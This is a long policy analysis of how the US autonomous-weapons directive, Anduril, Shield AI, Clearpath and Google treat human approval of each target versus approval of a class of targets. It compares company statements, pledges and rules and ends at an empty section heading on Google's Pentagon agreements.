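# Defense technology companies on human approval of autonomous weapon targets

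## What approving a target means, and what US rules require

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can pick out and attack a target without further human help. Armed forces have had a few of these weapons for decades, and newer technology companies now build drones, vessels and software that would make such weapons far more common. These companies publicly disagree about what a human must decide before a weapon attacks. Anduril and Shield AI, two American makers of military drones and the software that runs them, favor autonomous weapons under a responsible commander, and both cite existing US rules. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian robot maker, refused in 2014 to build weapons that take humans out of the decision. Google ruled out all weapons work from 2018 until February 2025.

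Much of the disagreement is about whether a human must approve each target or can approve a kind of target for a given area and time.

### Individual and class approval

Under individual approval, a human approves each particular target before the weapon attacks it. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, worked roughly this way. A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area, finds a target and destroys it by crashing into it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators largely piloted the Switchblade themselves and gave up control only for the final dive. Onboard guidance could then keep following the selected target even if the data link failed.

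Under class approval, a human approves a kind of target, usually within a set area and time, and the weapon picks the particular targets. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emitters and destroys them. By launching one, a crew approves enemy radars as a kind of target, and the drone then picks a particular radar based on what its sensors detect.

Under class approval, a commander who limits an attack to tanks inside a ten-kilometer square for one hour still makes a substantial decision and can answer for it. But the commander has not looked at the particular object the weapon will hit. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, no human check will catch the error before the strike.

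An attack has four steps: find an object, identify it, select it as a target, and engage it (by firing at it or diving into it). Machines do much of the finding and identifying even in weapons that few people would call autonomous, so the debate is mostly about selection and engagement. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon cannot attack until a human approves. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can attack by itself while a human supervises and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, no human is involved after launch. Ukrainian intelligence puts the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, in this last group. It can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control.

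The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these three positions to the categories in US policy.

| Human's position | Find and identify | Select | Engage | US category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Human or machine | Human | Machine, after the human has selected | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Machine | Machine, under supervision | Machine, unless a human stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
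| Absent after launch | Machine | Machine | Machine | Autonomous |

The loop terms describe when a human can step in but not what the human approved, which causes a lot of confusion. A spokesman could loosely describe someone who approves a mission against "enemy armor in this valley" as in the loop, because that person approved something before any shot was fired. By the stricter usage in the table, that person has given class approval and is at most on the loop from then on.

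### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The current public version, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. Its glossary calls a weapon autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."

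Operator-supervised weapons are designed to let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service contrasts these weapons, which have a human on the loop, with fully autonomous weapons, but the glossary classes them as a subset of autonomous weapons.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The machine may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones and time the shot, but the operator must make the selection.

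The glossary describes a specific target group as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of enemy vessels. A semi-autonomous weapon may therefore attack a group that a human selected as a whole. An operator who selects a formation of twelve tanks does not have to approve each tank. Even the most restrictive category in US policy does not require a human to approve each target individually.

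Under the same entry, a general class of targets, or a specific type such as one model of tank, "does not constitute a specific target group." A human who approves only a class has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense. The weapon selects the target, so it counts as autonomous under US policy, whereas it would be semi-autonomous if the human had selected a specific group.

Just Security criticizes the Pentagon for not making clear how tightly bound a target group must be, and suggests that the wording "could" rule out categories as broad as any armored vehicle. The glossary rules out such categories more firmly than the article suggests. But the article also gives a harder example, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The definition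 does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The operator did select that group, but it no longer exists as one, and the drones would have to identify its former members on their own.

Older missiles raise a milder version of the same problem. The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on only after launch. A missile that locks on after launch attacks what its seeker finds when the seeker switches on. Tactics and procedures are supposed to make it likely that only the selected targets are in view then. Whether the missile attacks the target a human chose therefore depends partly on where and when the crew fires it.

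The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend. Some weapons can carry out an entire attack alone, and only doctrine requires an operator to take part in the decision. If a weapon is built with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, the directive applies the stricter rules for autonomous weapons. It also forbids commanders to use or modify either kind of weapon in a way that requires senior approval unless they have that approval.

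### What the directive requires

The directive requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon it covers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Its glossary does not define this phrase. The Congressional Research Service primer quotes a US government white paper of August 2018, which calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of a single weapon. The primer adds that human judgment means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. On that reading, a commander could meet the standard by approving a class of targets without seeing any individual target.

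Other clauses are stricter, and they limit class approval without forbidding it. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop the engagement or get further input from the operator. Operators must have a clear way to switch functions on and off, and the department must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

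The main US safeguard for autonomous weapons is senior review, which happens twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The closest review of how a weapon will choose targets comes at the first stage, years before any battle, when the three officials must verify, among other things, that its logic for selecting and engaging targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

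Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles and select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets. For bases and crewed platforms, the exemption covers sudden or massed attacks, which leave little time to approve each shot. Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons for use against materiel are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need.

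The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a clause on jamming that required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost its link would not select new targets by itself. The 2023 version dropped the clause. This probably has little practical effect, since a weapon intended to select targets by itself after losing its link would now count as autonomous and need senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision turned a vague review process into a usable procedure, with a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized this continuity and named the waiver among the loopholes that remained from 2012.

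The Congressional Research Service notes that, "contrary to a number of news reports," the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The directive also does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out a process for officials to approve weapons without one.

In June 2026, a Defense Department official cited the directive for the assurance that "a human operator has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous functions, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This misdescribes the directive. Its glossary does not contain the term "in the loop", and its category of operator-supervised weapons is for systems that fire without waiting for approval.

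The official's assurance is harder to judge as a description of practice. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the department has not directly denied it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through review. The official may also have meant only that a human always activates the weapon and answers for it. In that case, the assurance is much weaker than it sounds, because the same would be true under class approval.

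### The pending revision

President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the defense secretary, 90 days to issue it, until September 3. The memorandum also requires an annual review of the directive.

It contains no instruction about who should approve targets. Its general policy favors speed, including the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for controllable AI. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes, and to take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition.

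The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend. A company that wanted the military to approve each target individually would therefore have to build that limit in openly from the start or decline the work. The memorandum came about four months after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons.

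Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order and requested answers to six questions by June 26. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, how the department would stop adversaries from manipulating hastily fielded weapons into causing incidents, and which staff would work on civilian harm. He expressed concern about any change that limits human judgment over the use of force, but he did not ask in any of the six questions whether a human must approve each target.

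Congress has a reason to legislate, because a directive is only the department's own policy. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) in June, warned that the executive branch does not need Congress to reinterpret a directive, waive it or change it "quietly." "Quietly" is somewhat too strong. Although Congress has no vote on changes to Directive 3000.09, the secretary must by law notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, and a more recent law requires notice of waivers.

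The Senate Armed Services Committee included its own rules in the draft of the annual defense bill it finished on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify part of what that requires. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also codify the directive's review process and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

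These requirements describe a human on the loop. Read literally, they might be stricter than the directive for a drone that keeps flying after jamming cuts its link, because nobody could then supervise or stop it. They would not require a human to approve each target. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who was assigned to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference with a law that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. Such a law would still have to specify whether the human decides on individual targets or on a class of targets.

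Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had also approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting in April without publishing it. Amoussou (2026), relaying the report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, writes that the existing rules assume a human operator initiates each action, while the new text envisages AI that could start some steps of the targeting process under human supervision. A defense official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. If both accounts are right, the change mainly affects the earlier steps of an attack, where software proposes targets and humans still decide. The doctrine is unpublished and its contents are known here only secondhand, so the evidence for anything more precise is weak.

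The September deadline passed, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign or reliable report of a new directive. The department's visible work has been on organization. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo with target dates for a new four-star command for drones and robotic systems, including the start of initial operations by October 1, 2027. The milestones Vincent lists do not include a revised directive. The department could have finished one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until it publishes a replacement, the January 2023 text is the US rule that outsiders can use to check a company's claim that it follows the rules.

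## Anduril and Shield AI: autonomy under a responsible commander

Anduril and Shield AI both appeal to these rules when they defend autonomous weapons, and they make similar arguments. They say that smarter weapons can distinguish military targets from civilians better than older ones can, and that jamming can cut the radio link needed for individual approval. They also say that armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades, and that the people who deploy a weapon remain responsible for what it does.

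### The shared case

Jim Carlson, Shield AI's general counsel and a former Marine attack helicopter pilot, gives the most careful version. As he wrote in *AI Engineering and the Ethics of War* (2023), the law of war already requires every attack to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep the risk to civilians proportionate to the military need. He argues that humans can meet those duties with any weapon if they understand what it can do, how it might fail and how to limit it. He lists several of the directive's requirements, including options to limit engagements by time, area and other parameters, which are the limits class approval relies on.

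Carlson compares autonomous weapons with the Hellfire missiles he used to fire. Some missed, but testing had shown how they were likely to miss, so he could choose a launch trajectory that kept the risk to non-combatants low. He expects autonomous weapons to fail occasionally too, but to give operators more ways to limit the damage. Today's guided munitions can do little more than steer to a laser spot or a GPS coordinate. Operators could order a smarter weapon to hit a location only if it confirms that an enemy military vehicle is there, and to abort otherwise. To Carlson, giving up such software for the sake of human control would be like taking the laser guidance off a Hellfire and making the pilot do all the aiming.

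The argument is strong for that weapon because a human has chosen the location, and the software can only call off a strike that would otherwise go ahead. The argument weakens as the area grows. Over ten square kilometers, the software would be choosing the target itself rather than checking a human's choice.

The Hellfire comparison is also limited because a missile that misses usually lands near the point the pilot chose, while an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a tractor as a tank will hit the tractor precisely and may repeat the mistake with every similar tractor. Tests predict such errors well only if the battlefield resembles the test range. Anduril's president, Christian Brose, accepted part of this in an interview with Douthat (2026), *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*. He called autonomous systems "by nature very finicky" and said that they perceive the world differently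 in a new environment and need some retraining there.

Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, argued in an April 2025 TED talk that remotely piloted weapons are vulnerable to jamming. According to Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*, he said an enemy need only "break the remote part" to make the whole system fail. Jamming is a real problem in Ukraine. Shield AI's president and co-founder, Brandon Tseng, says in Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army* that drones there face jammed GPS and communications on every mission. MacColl (2024), in *Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that drones from American startups almost universally failed to work through electronic warfare there.

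How much jamming affects human approval of targets depends on when the link breaks. If the operator has already selected a target, onboard guidance can finish the human-approved attack, as on the Switchblade. The weapon has to select a target itself only if the link breaks before anyone has seen one. Much of the industry's work on jamming does not involve selecting targets. Carlson writes that Shield AI mainly wants uncrewed aircraft to fly reconnaissance without a constant link, and that its focus is "not on automating lethality."

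Brose says another way to deal with jamming is to keep a human nearby. Anduril is building a robotic fighter for the US Air Force that will fly alongside crewed jets, so that a pilot in the same airspace can stay in contact with it. Brose calls that contact "a necessity" for using the technology ethically. He also believes that skilled pilots still steer many of the attack drones in Ukraine into their targets and that automation there remains limited, although long-range strikes into Russia would probably need more of it. The argument from jamming is therefore strongest for long-range attacks, where no human can stay nearby.

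As precedents, Luckey cites the Aegis system on American destroyers, which can lock on and fire by itself, and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles and drones. Carlson cites the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s, which could search for Soviet vessels and attack them. Tseng (2023), in *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security*, uses the same example in almost the same words, and both Carlson and Tseng call the missile "arguably the first operational fully autonomous weapon."

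These examples show that autonomous weapons are not new, but they are weaker evidence about weapons that seek out vehicles or people on land. An incoming missile can be identified by its speed and course, which few civilian objects share. The anti-ship Tomahawk is a closer parallel, because it had to find warships in waters that merchant ships also used. Tseng told the Senate that people were skeptical of the Tomahawk at first and that it is now "a generally trusted technology." But the Navy retired the anti-ship version in the 1990s, and the trust he describes is mainly in the land-attack versions, which fly to targets that humans chose beforehand.

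The claim about responsibility has the strongest legal basis. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that domestic law and treaties on the conduct of war, as well as Pentagon policy, "essentially require human responsibility and accountability for the use of force." A commander can also meet that requirement by approving a class of targets, so the claim is correct but doesn't settle whether a human must approve each target.

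### Anduril: an accountable human, not always a deciding one

Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told the Senate in December 2023 that the government should regulate how forces use autonomous systems, not how companies develop them. He pointed to anti-radiation weapons, which home in on enemy radars and already strike autonomously in scenarios that commanders set.

His example is class approval: as with the Harpy, the commander approves only the kind of target. (Pilots can also fire some anti-radiation missiles at one particular radar that is already transmitting. A human has then selected the target, and the example no longer shows a weapon choosing for itself.)

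Schimpf's principle would also change who judges a weapon's targeting logic, and when. Under the directive, senior officials examine that logic most closely before formal development. A rule that covered only the weapon's use would leave the judgment to commanders in the field, who can decide where to send a weapon but cannot easily inspect how it recognizes a target.

Luckey also argued on Fox News Sunday in December 2025 that life-and-death decisions are too morally fraught to make without the best technology available, Thubron reports in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*. He said there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology," even if it allows people to say they never let a robot decide who lives and who dies.

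His favorite comparison is with land mines. According to MacColl, he implied in 2024 that fully autonomous weapons were no worse than mines. In the TED talk he went further, arguing that refusing AI leaves armies with mines that cannot tell "a school bus full of children" from Russian armor.

This argument is hard to rebut when the alternative is a mine that explodes under any vehicle, because no human is watching the mine and better sensors can only help. But people who want individual approval want a weapon with the same sensors and software, plus a human who looks at the target before the strike. Luckey says that anyone who kills in war should minimize collateral damage and be "as certain as you can." That standard would favor adding the human whenever the human catches errors that the software misses. He answers that large wars do not allow one person per weapon and that radio links fail.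 His moral argument therefore works only where no human can check the target in time.

Trae Stephens, another Anduril co-founder, sounded much closer to supporting human approval of each strike in February 2023. In Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023), the journalist Kara Swisher asked him whether a person decides on the strike when Anduril's loitering munition, the Altius, is used. "Yeah, absolutely," he replied. "You want a human in the loop on these decisions." He added that Anduril's technology ensures "an accountable, responsible party in the loop" for every decision that could involve lethality.

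Anduril later clarified that Stephens had not meant that a human must always make the decision. This changes "in the loop" from describing an operator who sees the target and decides to strike it to describing someone who will answer for the strike, whether or not they saw the target. Part of the interview supports the later reading, since Stephens said that people want someone to hold responsible for mistakes and that blame becomes unclear when a machine makes them. But he had been asked who decides, and his first answer was that a person does.

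Brose gave the company's most detailed recent account in May 2026. He said he could "absolutely" imagine the United States building and using lethal autonomous weapons, and he set two conditions. The first is that a weapon sent out to hunt targets would have to meet a far higher bar than one that defends people against incoming missiles, where human defenders may be too slow to save themselves. The second is where the weapon is used. When the United States goes to war, it declares areas of active hostilities and warns fishermen, merchant ships and civilian aircraft to stay out. Inside such an area, Brose said, commanders could delegate more to machines with less risk of killing civilians or their own troops.

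This is class approval over an entire war zone. It is most plausible at sea and in the air, where Brose's examples come from, since a fishing boat can leave or avoid the area. In a city, many residents will be unable or unwilling to leave after a declaration, and the weapon would still have to tell them from soldiers.

Brose also holds that a company should not veto particular uses of its weapons and should decline government work if it cannot accept those uses. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), Luckey similarly objects to technology executives having more power over foreign policy than the president.

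### What Anduril's products leave to the operator

Anduril describes the Altius as leaving more decisions to the operator than its leaders' arguments would require. When the company launched the armed versions in October 2022, it called the drone autonomous and advertised "autonomous coordinated strike, target recognition and collaborative teaming," according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*. Four months later, Stephens described an operator who sees the target and then switches the drone from surveillance to attack.

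The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024) recounts a 2023 demonstration that fits his description. One soldier sent a pair of Altius drones, one with sensors and one with a warhead, to search for signals. After the search identified a surface-to-air missile site, the soldier marked it as hostile and authorized a strike. The software then sent the sensor drone to assess the damage. Anduril told the outlet that the operator keeps "custody of key decisions," including the order to strike an identified target, and that onboard software then carries out the final attack.

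This is individual approval. "Autonomous" in the launch advertising evidently covered flying, searching and recognizing, while a human decided whether to strike. Anduril also markets human control as a military advantage. In a release reproduced in Defence Industry Europe's *ALTIUS-700M hits all targets in successful test of largest loitering munition*, it promises the operator "decisive control over tasking and terminal execution" without "the repercussions of fire and forget." These accounts describe how operators use the drone, but the directive classes a weapon as autonomous by what it can do, and the accounts do not rule out that the drone could attack without an order.

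Bolt-M, a smaller armed Anduril drone, has a similar design. According to Frag Out! Magazine's *Anduril Unveils Bolt & Bolt-M*, an operator can draw a box on the screen to select a particular object, which the software then tracks.

The robotic fighter, called Fury, operates with more autonomy. Brose says it launches without human control, maneuvers by itself and fires weapons under human supervision. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* describes Fury, together with Anduril's Lattice software, as having a human on the loop. Neither account specifies whether the supervisor must approve each shot. Anduril's wording is looser still for Thunder, a newer aircraft that can carry munitions. Janes quotes the company as saying Thunder can "act on pilot intent" autonomously.

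Luckey has also said that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets humans take control, as Mind Matters (2025) reported. He is in effect promising a human on the loop, which fits poorly with his argument about jamming, because an operator who cannot send an approval through jamming usually cannot send a stop command either. The remaining safeguards are then those set before launch, such as a time limit or a boundary the weapon will not cross.

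### Shield AI: which decision is human?

Tseng's public statements on human control became firmer between 2023 and 2026. In his December 2023 Senate statement, he quoted the directive's standard of appropriate human judgment and said Shield AI builds accordingly. In October 2024, Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, told MacColl that using lethal force is a moral decision he has had to make himself, and that "it will always be a human decision." MacColl describes him as firmly opposed to fully autonomous weapons. In 2026, he told Masters of Scale that the decision to use lethal force is "100% a human decision" and that this is the policy of Shield AI, the US military and NATO.

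Tseng does not specify which decision he means. It could be the decision to strike a particular target, which he describes when he defends the US military's care with force. In his account, analysts study a building and estimate who is inside, and commanders called off 25 missions for every Hellfire they fired from a Predator drone. He says officers watch video from the V-BAT, Shield AI's reconnaissance drone, in an operations center, as they did with the Predator's, and decide whether to use force.

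But Tseng also told MacColl that a single person could command a million drones. No one could examine the targets for that many. In the 2026 interview he added that, once a human has decided, the system helps execute "the commander's intent." Commander's intent is a statement of what an operation must achieve, and it can be as broad as stopping an enemy column from crossing a river. If the human decides only that, the machines choose which vehicles to destroy.

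The anti-ship Tomahawk, which Tseng calls fully autonomous and presents to the Senate as a success, illustrates this ambiguity. If a crew launching it toward Soviet ships would have made the human decision he requires, then that decision can consist of approving a class of targets. Otherwise, the US military fielded a weapon forty years ago that violated his principle. The first reading fits his other statements better, since he also says that autonomous systems will not make lethal decisions "if humans have not allowed them to do so," which implies that humans could allow it.

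Tseng's claim about US policy holds only on that broad reading. The directive does not require a human to select each target, and his own Senate statement noted that its standard applies to "lethal autonomous weapon systems," which would make no sense if the policy banned them. Brose reads the directive more accurately. He told Douthat that under it "you're not not allowed" to automate the whole sequence from finding a target to attacking it, or to build a lethal autonomous weapon.

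MacColl sides with Tseng because the US military does not currently buy fully autonomous weapons, but what the military buys can change without any change of policy. The Senate's draft defense bill would not turn Tseng's principle into law either. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would require commanders to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, which is closer to Anduril's idea of an accountable party than to having a human decide on every strike.

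Shield AI also has limited ways to find out whether its customers follow its principle. Tseng said in 2026 that about two-thirds of the company's revenue in the previous year came from abroad. Foreign customers may choose not to share what happens on their missions. The company also sells tools that he says let two engineers build an AI pilot for a one-way attack drone in under two weeks. Unless contracts or the software restrict what such a pilot may attack, the customer decides how much to leave to the pilot.

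### Where the two companies differ

Much of the difference between the two companies is in tone. Luckey told a TED audience that he loves killer robots, while Tseng talks about the moral weight of a decision he has made in combat. Both companies cite old autonomous weapons as precedents and want humans to set limits and answer for the results. Both asked the Senate for light regulation in December 2023. Schimpf wanted rules on use only, and Tseng wanted "appropriate regulatory waivers" for national security. Neither company has publicly promised that a human will approve each target.

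The two companies differ on whether the human role is permanent. Tseng says lethal force will always be a human decision and presents this as company policy. Brose says what people are willing to condone will change with circumstances, and leaves the choice to elected officials. If the US government openly ordered weapons that hunt people without approval of each target, Anduril's stated position would allow it to build them, while Shield AI would have to refuse or explain what it had meant by a human decision. When MacColl asked what would happen if the United States changed its position, Tseng called it "a crazy hypothetical" and did not say what Shield AI would do.

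## Clearpath and Google: limits that companies set for themselves

Anduril and Shield AI cite the government's rules on autonomous weapons. Clearpath Robotics wrote its own rules in 2014, and Google did the same in 2018. Google has since dropped its ban on weapons work.

### Clearpath's open letter

On August 13, 2014, Ryan Gariepy, Clearpath's co-founder and chief technical officer, published an open letter calling for an international ban on "killer robots." The company, based in Kitchener, Ontario, had 56 employees and built uncrewed vehicles for customers including the Canadian and US defense departments. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) reprints the letter and describes Clearpath as apparently the first company to take this position.

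Gariepy defined killer robots as weapons for which "a human does not make the final decision" before they take potentially lethal action. He conceded that a computer might make fewer rash decisions under fire than a soldier, but argued that a robot could not recognize and refuse an inhumane order. He also argued that computers would not be able to judge whether a target is legitimate or an attack is proportionate in the foreseeable future. He expected that people who owned such weapons would come to value human life less.

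He added a technical reason at a United Nations meeting in Geneva the next year, The New Atlantis (2015) reported. Neural networks that outperformed humans at classifying images could also misclassify a picture after a change too small for a person to notice, and under class approval no human would catch the error.

Clearpath promised not to make armed robots that "remove humans from the loop." It continued to offer its military customers autonomous vehicles, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue. The promise would have allowed an armed robot that a soldier fires by remote control, although Gariepy said in Robohub's *Clearpath’s public stance on Killer Robots sets precedence in corporate responsibility* (2014) that Clearpath did not build lethal weapons at all.

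Gariepy's definition seems most naturally to require individual approval, because each strike is a potentially lethal action and a human would have to make the final decision on each one. His doubt that computers can judge a target's legitimacy also supports this reading, since under class approval the computer must make that judgment about every object it attacks. On this reading, Clearpath's limit would be stricter than the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which lets an operator approve a whole formation of tanks at once.

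The letter's wording leaves some room for class approval. A crew that launches a Harpy at enemy radars could argue that the launch was the final human decision and that the drone only carried it out. The letter has no rule about kinds of target, areas or times that would settle the matter. In a 2015 interview with Morley, *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy*, Gariepy asked more loosely for "an element of human involvement when a system decides to take lethal force," which a human on the loop could provide.

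Gariepy applied the limit broadly when the case was clear. The New Atlantis's reporter asked whether he would write navigation software for an autonomous tank if someone else built the fire controls. He said no, because the tank would still be a lethal autonomous weapon. Asked about harder cases, such as software that diverts a missile away from people, he replied, "I don't want to think about all that. I have a business to run." He said he could change his mind or decide case by case, and that he wanted a law so that he would not have to.

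### The later pledges

Gariepy was the first to sign a 2017 open letter to the United Nations on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Clearpath Robotics (2017). The 116 founders of robotics and AI companies who signed it came from 26 countries and included Elon Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman. They asked governments to act but did not commit their own companies to anything.

On July 18, 2018, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, announced its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. More than 160 companies and organizations signed it, including Clearpath and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to "support" any of these activities (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The ban on "support" makes the pledge broader than a promise not to build such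 weapons, and it could cover a company that supplies only a component.

The pledge also states a moral principle, quoted in Fortune (2018), that people should never leave "the decision to take a human life" to a machine. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) reports that the pledge describes the weapons as selecting and engaging targets "without human intervention." The US definition of an autonomous weapon is similar but uses the phrase "without *further* intervention" after activation. The word "further" matters for class approval because, without it, a manufacturer could argue that the launch was itself a human intervention and that the pledge therefore doesn't cover the weapon. The moral principle makes that argument hard to defend for weapons that target people.

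In October 2022, Clearpath joined Boston Dynamics and four other robotics companies in an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The promise also covers remotely operated weapons, so it applies to those robots even if a human approves every target. But the signatories wrote that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

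Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory automation, completed its purchase of Clearpath on October 2, 2023 (Rockwell Automation, 2023). Gariepy became Rockwell's vice president for robotics, according to Automation Magazine's *Rockwell Automation stakes its claim in the future of robotics*. Clearpath's 2017 statement against autonomous weapons was apparently still on its website in July 2026. This is weak evidence that the pledge stands, since companies often leave old announcements online. It is unclear whether Rockwell considers itself bound by any of the three commitments.

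### Google after Project Maven

Google adopted its limit after employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. Google used machine learning to identify and classify objects in images, including footage from military drones. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the following month. Google then decided not to renew the contract. Days later, on June 7, it published its AI Principles (CBS News, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

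Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or for any technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people." It said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

This excluded a line of business but set no rule about who approves targets. Google would have had to turn down a missile that needs a human's approval for every shot as well as a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own. Maven was for finding and identifying objects, and analysts could have used it while humans selected every target. The employees objected to helping with the attack at all. Elsewhere in the principles, Google promised "appropriate human direction and control" of its AI, but this applied to all its products and did not specify which decisions a human must make.

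It is debatable whether the principles would have ruled out Maven. Software that labels vehicles in a video doesn't injure anyone, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how soon a strike follows. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not say how anyone would hold the company to its promises. Google's *AI Principles* also warned that the list of excluded uses "may evolve."

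When DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, the agreement barred military and intelligence uses of its technology, according to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, quoted in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026). The 2018 pledge added a public promise specifically about autonomous weapons. It covered DeepMind and not Google as a whole, but that distinction matters much less now because Google DeepMind develops Gemini, the AI model that Google sells to the Pentagon.

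### The revision of February 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google removed its entire list of AI uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons. In its current *AI Principles*, Google instead promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its AI with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. That sentence, which does not mention weapons or targets, was still in the version that ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles* captured in September 2026.

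Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave the reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks for its use. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership. They believed democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should therefore cooperate on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security."

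These are reasons for working with armed forces, which the 2018 principles already allowed in many areas. They do not explain why that work should include weapons, or what a human should decide before a weapon attacks. Hassabis later claimed in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles," according to Turner. His claim is wrong about the text, which no longer banned weapons, though Google may have meant to keep judging individual projects much as before.

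Critics objected to both the new wording and how easily Google could change its principles. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless." *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the American privacy group EPIC, urged the company to keep its earlier promises. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argued that the reversal showed why voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law. The organization was unsure how far Google had followed the old principles, but noted that employees had at least been able to cite them when they objected to a project.

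### Google's agreements with the Pentagon

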